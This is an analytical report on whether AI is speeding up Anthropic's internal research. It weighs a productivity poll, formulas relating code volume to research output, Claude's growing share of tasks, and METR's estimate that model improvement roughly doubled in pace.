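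In the poll, 130 research staff estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, than they would with no AI. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes some of the extra, low-priority work. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions how much the poll can show without details such as the exact question and how long people spent answering it.

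Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who was giving a personal opinion, tried to work out what eight times as much code would mean for a researcher's output. The simplest version of the calculation treats research as a combination of code and everything else:

research output = codeᵃ × other workᵇ, with a + b = 1

Here a is the share of time that coding took before AI. If that was half, and researchers do as much other work as before, eight times the code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If it was 30%, Kwa's formula gives about 1.9. The formula assumes that extra code stays useful without more of the other work, though each addition is worth less than the one before. In the 40-hour example, every piece of software needs a fixed amount of other work, so output could at most double if coding took half the week.

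Kwa's central estimate of the gain is about 2.5, but some colleagues disagree. AI may use more lines than a person would for the same function, and much of the new code may be barely useful. One colleague, Nate Rush, suggested that such effects could reduce the eightfold increase to about 2.5 times as much real code. The formula then gives a gain of 1.6. Anthropic could narrow this range by checking how much of its new code it could delete without losing anything it needs.

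The 26% figure comes closer to measuring work because it covers tasks instead of text. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude graded AI's part on the research group Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" presumably refers to the second-highest level, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

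In January, an Anthropic spokesperson put AI's share of the company's code at 70% to 90%. In February, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work. So AI was writing most of the code while people still led nearly all the work. Both figures depend on loose judgements, since one comes from a model grading another and the other is a spokesperson's range, but the gap between them is far too wide to be explained by that. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90% of it, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

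Over the next six months, Claude went from leading almost none of the work to leading a quarter of it. Its share of the code started that period at 70%, so it could rise by at most 30 points. Once AI writes most of the code, its share has little room to rise, even if AI takes on much more of the job.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR assessed whether this is producing better models sooner. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025.

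Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the measurement behind this, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before for Anthropic's models, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models, which the public can't use, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

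METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, a figure unrelated to the 80% of merged lines. If progress went from one unit a year to two, AI would account for about 0.8 of the added unit by this estimate. Other changes at the company, such as better research ideas, could explain the rest. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

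Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers also need computing power for experiments. If AI lets them test more ideas, the company has a reason to buy more of it, and some of the acceleration then comes from the purchase. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

progress = research labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

If AI doubles the effective labour and Anthropic doubles the computing power to match, progress doubles. The extra labour alone would have raised progress 1.46 times, so AI directly contributes 46% of the increase. Tadepalli uses this kind of reasoning to put AI's share below half. Whether that is fairer than METR's 80% depends on who gets credit for the computing power that Anthropic bought because AI had made it more useful.

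Readers can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The benchmarks also consist of tasks with clear goals, so progress on them may not carry over to messier work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Slow code review evidently isn't holding Anthropic back as much as it held back the companies Chen and Stratton studied.

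Eight times as much code is reasonably consistent with progress about twice as fast. Kwa's simplest calculation converts the eightfold increase into 2.8 times as much output per researcher. Greenblatt's formula converts that into progress about 1.8 times as fast, if computing power stays the same. This is close to METR's 1.9, but the agreement is weak evidence for either formula. The code comparison starts from 2024 or earlier, while METR's baseline includes months in 2025 when Claude was already writing some of the code.
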